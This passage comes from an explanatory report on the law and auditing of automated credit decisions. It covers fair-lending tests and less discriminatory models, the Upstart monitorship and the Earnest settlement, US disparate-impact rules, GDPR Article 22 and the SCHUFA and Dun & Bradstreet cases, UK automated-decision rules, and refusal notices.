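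A low ratio may reflect differences in income or debt between the groups, so the auditor might compare only applicants with similar finances. If the gap nearly disappears, the bank has a plausible defence. But the auditor has to choose what to adjust for, and an adjustment can remove the effect the test was meant to find. For example, if the engine penalises applicants from certain colleges, comparing only applicants from the same college will hide the effect of the penalty.

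### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Discrimination law distinguishes between treating someone worse because of race and using a neutral policy that harms one racial group more than another, which is called disparate impact. Where the law recognises disparate impact, a gap in outcomes isn't automatically illegal. The lender can defend its policy by showing that the policy meets a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory one would meet that need comparably well.

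For a credit model, this means building alternatives. Developers can remove a feature, combine features differently, or change what the computer minimises when it fits the model:

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

When λ is zero, training optimizes only for accuracy. Raising λ produces a smaller gap but slightly worse predictions. The developers need data on race, or estimates of it, to calculate the gap, but the finished model doesn't use an applicant's race as an input.

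Suppose Marsh's bank tests three models, each set to approve the same number of people:

| Model | Defaults per 100 loans | Approval ratio | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.0 | 0.75 | 259 |
| Without months in job | 4.1 | 0.83 | 253 |
| Without months in job or card use | 5.2 | 0.91 | 181 |

The third model is clearly expensive, but the second is harder to judge. On 1,800 loans a day, a loss of 6.5 per loan adds up to more than 4 million a year, which is enough to matter to a bank. But if the test covered 3,000 loans, the difference between default rates of 4.0 and 4.1 percent is only three defaults, and a different sample could have reversed it. The comparison is also partly guesswork, because the second model would approve some people whom the bank has always refused. Upstart and its independent monitor disagreed about this kind of comparison.

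### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart, the lending marketplace described earlier, used information about applicants' education in its model. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned about the effect on Black and Hispanic borrowers. In December 2020, the groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor would choose the tests itself after consulting the parties and reviewing Upstart's data. Relman Colfax worked with two analytics companies, Sentrana and BLDS.

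Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) was the first of four public reports. In the second, Relman Colfax reported "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approvals between Black and white applicants. The gaps were not adjusted for creditworthiness, and Relman Colfax did not treat them as proof of a violation. Under its method, they triggered a search for alternative models.

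The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy, or stand-in, for race. This mattered given the worries about education, but the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) pointed out that variables can act as a proxy in combination even if none does so alone, and that the tests could not rule this out. The monitor also found no gaps in pricing, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024).

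By September 2022 the monitor had identified an alternative that it believed would probably have been viable and would have reduced the gaps for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, according to Relman Colfax's page about the case. The monitor therefore couldn't sensibly recommend that alternative, and instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models.

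Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, except the standard for deciding when an alternative model performs comparably. The monitor, Relman Colfax, wanted the standard to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform, which would probably make the second model in the example above acceptable. Upstart objected that this would reduce accuracy too much and proposed its own standard, which it claimed could substantially reduce the gaps. The monitor did not validate that claim, and the work ended in March 2024 without agreement.

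The monitor has the better argument on statistics. If an alternative has to match the current model exactly, random variation in the test data can disqualify it. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes a passage from the final report that discusses this problem. But a small test could also make a noticeably worse model look comparable. The parties could have agreed on a maximum acceptable loss and a minimum sample size before testing.

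### The Earnest settlement

Unlike Upstart, which invited its monitor in, the student lender Earnest Operations came under investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General. On 10 July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million. The Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers. The settlement avoided a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

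The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Earnest used a three-stage process in which "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early. An auditor who tested only the model's scores would have missed those rules. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the model's inputs included the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts can then get different scores because of where they studied. If Black students more often attend colleges with high default rates, a model can reject them more often even if race is not one of its inputs.

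The Attorney General's allegations also covered manual underwriting by Earnest's staff. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, both the models and the override processes allegedly lacked proper oversight and testing for discriminatory effects. A fairness test should therefore also compare override rates across groups. If officers approve 10% of the white applicants refused by the engine and 4% of the Black applicants it refused, their overrides add a racial gap beyond any in the engine's own decisions.

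Besides paying, Earnest had to set up a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). It also had to report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

### US disparate-impact law after the 2026 rule

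Federal policy was already moving the other way. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB proposed to delete the test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

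The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. It states that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, although intentional discrimination remains illegal. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB would no longer use disparate-impact analysis under ECOA. Under Regulation B, a lender with a ratio of 0.75 no longer has to look for a less discriminatory model.

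Two lawsuits could change this. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington in May 2026 with three other plaintiffs, including BLDS, from the Upstart monitoring team, and SolasAI, a software developer. BLDS and SolasAI sell statistical analysis to lenders, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. Written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the CFPB, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit in Boston's federal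 district on 29 October.

Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States also have their own laws, and Massachusetts relied partly on its consumer protection act in its action against Earnest. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

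New Jersey went further and adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race in lending, which federal law forbids. It also objects that, as it reads the rule, lenders would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero (2026) reported the suit in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. If the argument about race succeeds, it could also threaten model searches that use race to calculate the gap between racial groups, even when the finished model never receives race as an input.

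A lender that operates nationally therefore still has good reason to test. If it stops now and a court restores the effects test in 2028, it will have no results for the years in between and may have deleted the applications needed to produce them.

### Who should do the checking?

| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Examination by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually broad, all year round | Whatever the agreement allows | Legal power to demand records |
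| Independence | The bank employs the auditors | The bank often pays, and may choose the firm | Independent of the bank, but government priorities change |
| Power to force a change | Depends on the directors | Usually none | Orders and penalties |
| Publication | Rare | If the agreement provides for it | Usually only after enforcement |

Internal auditors are best placed to replay decisions every night and follow up a strange result the next morning, but they work for the people whose choices they criticise. Internal checks at both Bank of America and Commonwealth Bank missed long-standing faults.

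An outside auditor can bring specialist skills and has less to lose by reporting bad news, though a firm that wants its contract renewed still risks losing that work. The Upstart monitor had unusually strong terms, including public reports and the freedom to choose its own tests, but it could not make Upstart accept its main recommendation.

Regulators can check a bank's automated decisions, but an examiner visits many banks and can study only a few files or models at each, and what she looks for depends on current policy. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a chapter of the examiners' manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), lists the characteristics that lenders may not hold against an applicant, such as religion, marital status and age. An examiner can check whether a decision engine uses any of them directly. Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, so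 she has less reason to check whether using card activity or a college's default rate produces a result similar to using one of those characteristics.

The auditor should choose the sample, because a bank that picks the files can leave out those that show problems. The auditor should also get a frozen copy of the model on the first day, so that an update during the audit doesn't leave her with findings about a model the bank no longer uses.

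## When does the law treat a score as the decision?

European data protection law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Helen Marsh's bank could hardly deny that it made such a decision, because nobody there read her application. The law is harder to apply when a bank buys scores from a credit bureau and makes the final decision itself, or has a clerk confirm each result. Whether the customer has the extra rights then depends on what counts as a decision and how much a person has to do before it is no longer automated.

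### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which is what happened to Marsh.

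The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a ban rather than a right that customers have to claim, so a company can break it even if no customer objects. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out the three exceptions. A bank may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. In each case the customer must at least be able to have a person intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

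A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. An automated decision can use such data only if the person has given explicit consent or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. An engine that reads account transactions could break this rule if it treated payments to a clinic as a warning sign.

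The contract exception seems to suit banks best, but it is unclear when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Loan officers approved and refused loans for decades, so a bank can lend without automated refusals. The bank could reply that it needs automation to give 3,000 applicants a day an immediate answer. Consent is hard to rely on if a bank has no loan officers, because it has no alternative to offer a customer who refuses an automated decision.

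### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, predicts whether a person will repay by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

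SCHUFA told OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It wouldn't disclose which factors it had used or how much weight each carried, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

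The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges considered the word broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The calculation was also clearly automated. It was harder to establish that the score itself affected the person, because a score has no effect until someone uses it. The judges relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". They concluded that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

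The judges wanted to close a gap in protection that arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the lender about the logic behind it, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it wouldn't have to tell her, because it would have made no decision.

Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the bureau "rather than just on the lender", so the lender must still comply too. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. A company that rents out credit models could therefore be making automated decisions about its clients' customers.

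In the bureau's case, the second condition, "solely automated", applies to the calculation of the score, and no bank employee takes part in that. An officer who signs every refusal therefore can't affect whether that condition is met. He can affect only the third, by making the bank follow the score less closely.

### What does "draws strongly" mean?

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU didn't say what percentage of low scorers a bank must refuse for this to apply, and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* asks what the court's wording means in practice. Suppose three banks buy the same score. The first refuses 99% of people with low scores, the second 80%, and the third 50%. The bureau does the same calculation for all three, but it makes an automated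 decision when it sends a score to the first bank and probably doesn't when it sends one to the third. It may not know how often each bank refuses people with low scores.

Refusal rates can also mislead. A bank whose officers study every file might still refuse 95% of low scorers because most of them are bad risks.

The test is harder still to apply when the score is one input among many. Marsh's bureau sent a report but no score, so the automated decision was clearly the bank's. But suppose the bureau had also sent a score, which the model used along with 30 other features. The bank could rerun a day's 1,200 refusals with an average bureau score in place of the real one. If 1,100 were still refused, it would be hard to say that the bank drew strongly on the score. If only 200 were, the bureau would be making most of the bank's decisions. The judgment doesn't require this rerun, but it would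 give a court better evidence than the refusal rate.

### The question left for Germany

The CJEU didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, because an exception might have covered its scoring, most likely the one for legal authorisation. Under Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a company may use a score to decide on a contract only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant, and those data include more than addresses. But the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about relying on this paragraph, because it regulates only the use of scores and not their production.

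Michalsons notes that the case returned to the Wiesbaden court to settle that point. If Paragraph 31 fails, SCHUFA would lose the only German provision that the court thought could authorise its scoring. It might then turn to the contract exception, which requires a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides how to use personal data. That wording doesn't obviously require the contract to be with SCHUFA, so SCHUFA could argue that the person's loan contract with the bank is enough. The CJEU did not consider this argument.

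According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards against errors and discrimination, as well as the customer's rights to human intervention and to contest the result, so German legislators can't just declare scoring lawful. The law also can't set in advance how the bureau's interests weigh against those of the person being scored.

### The proposal to relax Article 22

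In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law (separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the AI Act). One change would have made clear that a company may automate a decision under Article 22 even if a person could have made it. That would have largely settled the argument over "necessary" in the banks' favour.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, reports that the Council's first compromise text appears to leave it out. EDRi welcomed this, and said in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's plan would weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

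The governments announced their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes amendments on sensitive data and AI training but none to Article 22, so the change is probably still not in the governments' position. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and Parliament could still try to revive the change. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

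### The British approach

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions.

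A British bank can now justify an automated refusal on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Previously, the refusal had to fit one of three exceptions. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists two remaining restrictions. Decisions that use sensitive data still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A bank also can't base an automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved public-interest purpose that it would not have to weigh against the customer's interests.

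In return, the bank has to provide four safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists them as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22 requires nearly the same safeguards from a bank that uses the contract exception. If that exception covers automated lending, the two systems differ less for loans than the slogans suggest.

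A ban on automated decisions and a right to challenge them differ in who has to act. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", which means the customer has to object. A ban also protects people who never learn that a computer refused them. A right to challenge does little for customers who can hardly get through to the bank, as Bank of America's cardholders found. But a ban with an unclear exception leaves honest banks unsure whether they may automate at all, and it doesn't get mistakes corrected faster for customers.

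The ICO's reading isn't final. It published the draft in March 2026, and on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, and it takes such a code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

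### Meaningful human involvement

Under the British rules, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should examine the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to alter the outcome. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and the bank should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

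These criteria apply to each decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. So a bank that oversees its engine through alarms, random samples and an emergency stop is still making solely automated decisions, however good its monitoring is. That isn't illegal, but the bank owes its customers the four safeguards.

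The ICO gives the example of a bank that profiles customers' spending and repayments and automatically decides whether to offer them a higher credit limit. Nobody reviews a case unless the customer challenges it. The ICO concludes that this process lacks meaningful human involvement, so a bank can't avoid the rules by promising a review on request. By contrast, when a clocking-in system records that an employee is often late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, the ICO treats the decision as the manager's.

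The British rules can cover a higher limit even though most customers would welcome it. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply only to "adverse" effects, but the general rules cover any significant effect. Automatic approvals like Commonwealth Bank's overdrafts could therefore be covered. The ICO also says an automatic freeze on a bank account can be a significant decision. If a bank can't tell which customers a type of decision will seriously affect, it should apply the safeguards to all of them.

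The draft is less convincing on simple rules. The ICO thinks a system that only applies a rule set by a person may not be making a decision of its own, as when a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept. By that reasoning, Marsh's bank could argue that a person made the decision when writing its bankruptcy rule, and that a customer refused under the rule has none of the four safeguards. That customer might need them more than Marsh does, because the bureau may have confused her with someone else. Bank of America's fraud filter was also little more than three rules. The final guidance should separate the bankruptcy rule from the shop's, because recording a bankruptcy against the right person takes more judgement than recognising a type of payment card.

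### Three designs

Suppose a bank relies on a bureau's score to sort its 3,000 daily applications. The score recommends approving 1,800 of them and refusing 1,200. The two legal tests would apply to three possible designs roughly as follows:

| Design | Does the bureau make an automated decision under EU law? | Does the bank make solely automated decisions under UK law? |
|---|---|---|
| The engine carries out every recommendation | Yes, for the refusals | Yes |
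| A clerk confirms every recommendation | Yes, for the refusals | Almost certainly |
| An officer changes one recommendation in ten | Depends on which ones she changes | Depends on how many files she examines |

In the first design, the bank's own refusals are also automated decisions under EU law, so the bank and the bureau each need an exception.

The clerk in the second design has 8.4 seconds for each application in a seven-hour day. She can't weigh the relevant data in that time, so her review fails the British test even if her job description gives her full authority. Her confirmations don't help the bureau in the EU either, because every low score still leads to a refusal. The bank's own refusals may also still count as "solely" automated, even though she confirms them. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO warned,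 when the UK still applied the EU's GDPR, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they wouldn't be penalised for overriding the system.

For the EU test, it matters which 300 recommendations the officer in the third design changes each day. If she turns 300 approvals into refusals, the bank still refuses every applicant with a low score and draws on the score as strongly as before. If she turns 300 refusals into approvals, the bank refuses only 900 of the 1,200 low scorers, or 75%. That is hard to describe as "almost all cases", though a court might still think the bank draws strongly on the score.

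The British test depends less on how many decisions the reviewer changes than on how many files she examines. If she opened only the 300 files in a referral band and changed every one, the other 2,700 decisions would be solely automated. If she led a team that properly examined all 3,000 and changed 300, all 3,000 could have meaningful human involvement. Even a reviewer who changes nothing could meet the test if the engine was right and the records show that she considered each case. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

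Examining all 3,000 files would take 100 officers at 30 files a day each. If the bank instead accepts that its decisions are automated, and 5% of the people it refuses ask for a person to look again, two officers can handle the 60 requests. A British bank therefore has good reason to choose automation with safeguards over a review it can't staff properly. A bank in the EU could make the same choice only if one of the exceptions applies.

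## What must a bank tell a refused customer, and how can the customer contest it?

Helen Marsh's bank told her it had refused her loan because her balances were too high compared with her card limits and she had recently made too many applications for credit. In the United States, a bank must give her such reasons whether a person or a computer made the decision. In the EU and the UK, her right to an explanation depends more on how the bank made the decision, but she may also have the right to have a person review it.

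Reasons help a customer contest a refusal only if she can compare them with facts she knows. Marsh can count her own recent applications. If the bank had told her only that she did not meet its lending criteria, she would have had nothing to check.

### The American refusal notice

ECOA requires US lenders to explain adverse actions. As the CFPB's Regulation B defines them, these include refusing credit in substantially the amount or on the terms the customer applied for, closing a credit account, making its terms worse, and refusing a request for a higher limit. If the bank had offered Marsh 5,000 and she had accepted, it would not have taken an adverse action, so it would not have had to explain why she couldn't have 9,000.

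The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the bank 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the customer. The bank can include its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask and the bank has another 30 days to answer. Marsh applied on 9 October 2026, so the bank could notify her as late as 8 November. If she then waited until the last day to ask, 7 January, the bank could wait until 6 February to give its reasons. The engine that decided her application stored the reason codes within seconds, so the bank would have no technical reason to take four months.

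The bank must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. Citing its internal policies or telling a customer that her score was too low isn't enough. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the official comments, more than four are unlikely to help. The bank must describe the factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one, even if the customer would find it odd. The comments give "age of automobile" as an example.

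If a bank automatically refuses someone under an eligibility rule, it has to name the factor that triggered the refusal, such as a bankruptcy. If a loan officer reviews an application from the referral band and refuses it, the reasons the bank gives have to come from both the score and the officer's review.

The comments also excuse a bank from explaining how or why a factor counted against the customer, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It doesn't have to state the figure it used either. Suppose a data feed had recorded that Marsh had been in her job for seven days instead of seven months, and the bank refused her for "length of employment". She might reasonably assume that seven months was too short, and never discover the error.

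### Why the sample form doesn't fit Marsh

Regulation B includes sample letters that lenders can copy. The first one in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a checklist of 23 specific reasons and a space for others. One reason, "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", fits Marsh's recent applications well, but none fits her card balances. The nearest is "excessive obligations in relation to income". However, she owes 4,650 on her cards, which is 15% of her annual income, and she passed the bank's test of whether she could afford the repayments. The model counted the balances against her because they took up 93% of her card limits.

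Under the official comments on the form, a lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the factor actually used. Marsh's bank has to write the actual reason in the space provided. This matters to Marsh because if she believes she owes too much for her income, she might look for a better-paid job when paying down her cards would have helped more.

### What the bank must say about the credit bureau

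The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the people who use their reports, requires a second set of disclosures. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that ECOA notices are meant to make lending decisions transparent and protect against discrimination, while FCRA notices tell consumers that a decision was based on negative information.

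Marsh's bank used a bureau report, so under section 1681m of the U.S. Code it must give her the bureau's name, address and telephone number. It must also tell her that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it, that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days, and that she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. If the bank used a credit score as the Act defines one, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The bureau sent no score, but the bank would have to check whether its own 571 points met the definition.

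The bank can't give those key factors in place of its reasons for the refusal. A customer's bureau score might be low because of a missed payment in 2023, while the bank refused her because of her current card balances. A letter listing only the missed payment would satisfy the FCRA but violate ECOA.

Neither law gives Marsh a right to have an employee reconsider her application. If one of the three recent applications belonged to another Helen Marsh, she could dispute it with the bureau, which would usually have 30 days to investigate. But the bank would not have to reopen her file after the correction, so she would have to apply again once the bank's 30-day block had expired. If the report were accurate but the bank had misread it, the bureau could not help her.

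The customer can also complain to a regulator or sue. Under ECOA, an individual can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages from a private lender. For most refused customers, that is too little to pay for a lawyer, unless the same fault affected many of them.

### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

Some lenders use models so complex that they struggle to identify why the model refused a particular person. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says these lenders must still give specific reasons. It adds that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The next section examines the technical question of whether lenders can extract accurate reasons from such models.

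In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI or complex models could not rely on the checklist's sample reasons if those reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused someone.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It explained that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had a strong enough interest in relying on the old documents. It left open the possibility of reissuing some of them.

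The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any document it withdrew, including the circulars. The rules that the circulars interpreted remain in force. In August 2026, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still required lenders to disclose the factors they had actually scored. The April 2026 overhaul of Regulation B removed the effects test and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes, but Cooley does not list refusal notices among the changes.

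The withdrawal has therefore made enforcement by the CFPB less likely without making an inaccurate notice legal. A lender that treated it as permission would be taking a risk, because customers generally have five years to sue under ECOA. A customer refused in October 2026 could still sue in 2031, when the CFPB may have other priorities. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can also act. NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

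### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau, had found her credit standing insufficient, although her credit score was good according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

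CK wanted to know how the bureau, Dun & Bradstreet, had reached its result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In a final ruling, an Austrian court found that the bureau had not given her this information, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. But the court did not specify what the bureau had to hand over, so CK asked the Vienna Administrative Court to enforce the ruling.

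The Vienna court considered requiring extensive disclosure, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes. CK would receive the data behind each factor, the formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. She would also receive other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated by the same rule. Those scores might have shown whether the bureau had treated her like everyone else, but the list would also have contained information about other people. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

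The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her personal data the bureau used and how, so that she can challenge the decision.

### Why a formula isn't an explanation

The judges decided that handing over an algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. To see why, suppose Marsh's model had only three features and the bank sent her this:

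ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.6 + 2.0 × share of card limits in use + 0.3 × recent applications − 0.02 × months in job

With 93%, three applications and seven months, the right-hand side comes to −1.98, which gives her a default probability p of 0.12. The formula is complete and accurate, but most customers couldn't use it, and those who could would also need to know the cut-off. A real model might contain hundreds of small decision trees, and she would learn even less from a printout of them all.

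The CJEU suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could work out from the formula above that it would have approved Marsh automatically if she had owed less than about 2,700 on her cards, with everything else unchanged. If she had owed between about 2,700 and 3,500, it would have referred her to a loan officer. She can understand both statements without algebra.

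But a statement like this mentions only her cards, so it wouldn't reveal that the bureau had recorded an application she never made. She also needs to see the data the bank used. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), drew a similar conclusion in a circular to the financial industry two weeks after the judgment. It expects a high standard, warns that a general description of how scoring works probably won't be enough, and requires the explanation to address the individual case. It also reminds companies that it can fine them.

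### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded the right of access where access would endanger a company's trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the provision as section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

A company that considers some of the information secret now has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. If Marsh's bank objected to disclosing its formula, the court could read the formula, let the bank keep the formula's numbers secret, and order the bank to give Marsh the three features, her own values for them and the statement about her card balances.

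Each statement of this kind would still reveal a little about the model's cutoffs, and a competitor who collected a few thousand of them could reconstruct much of a simple formula. But the competitor would have to persuade thousands of refused customers to share their letters, while each customer needs only her own. The bank's general claim to secrecy is therefore weak against a single applicant, and stronger against the Vienna court's list of other people's scores.

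The judgment has two practical limits. Companies have to give this explanation only when a customer asks for it. They normally have a month to respond, which they can extend by two months for complex requests. The customer also has to ask the right company. CK pursued the bureau, not the phone operator, and after the SCHUFA ruling a loan applicant may need to ask both the bureau and the bank.

CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, expects Swiss courts to interpret the similar right in Swiss law in line with the judgment. It says the judgment could also help interpret the AI Act's separate right to an explanation, which a later section covers.

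### A right to have a person look again

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, lets consumers contest an automated credit assessment as well as have it explained. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, mainly to consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros that aren't secured on a home. Article 18, in the copy on the legal website Lawplayer, gives consumers a right to human intervention if the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Guillem Izquierdo writes in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing* that a consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and its outcome.

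Article 18 does not contain the word "solely", which limits Article 22 of the GDPR to fully automated decisions. Marsh would have these rights even if a loan officer had read her score and refused her. A bank can't avoid them by hiring a clerk to confirm the engine's decisions, so a customer no longer has to find out whether a person took part in the decision before she can ask for a review.

A review would also let Marsh supply facts the engine didn't have. She could explain that she made all three applications while looking for this one loan. The bank's two reasons don't refer to her job, so she might not think to mention her four years at the hospital, but a good reviewer would ask. The directive doesn't guarantee a good reviewer or set a deadline for the review. An employee could review the application merely by rereading the same score, then repeat the refusal.

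Article 18 also protects some customers whom an engine wrongly approved. Once the bank has signed the agreement, it can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms on the grounds that it assessed the customer incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. A European bank with a fault like the one in Commonwealth Bank's calculator would have to honour the overdrafts.

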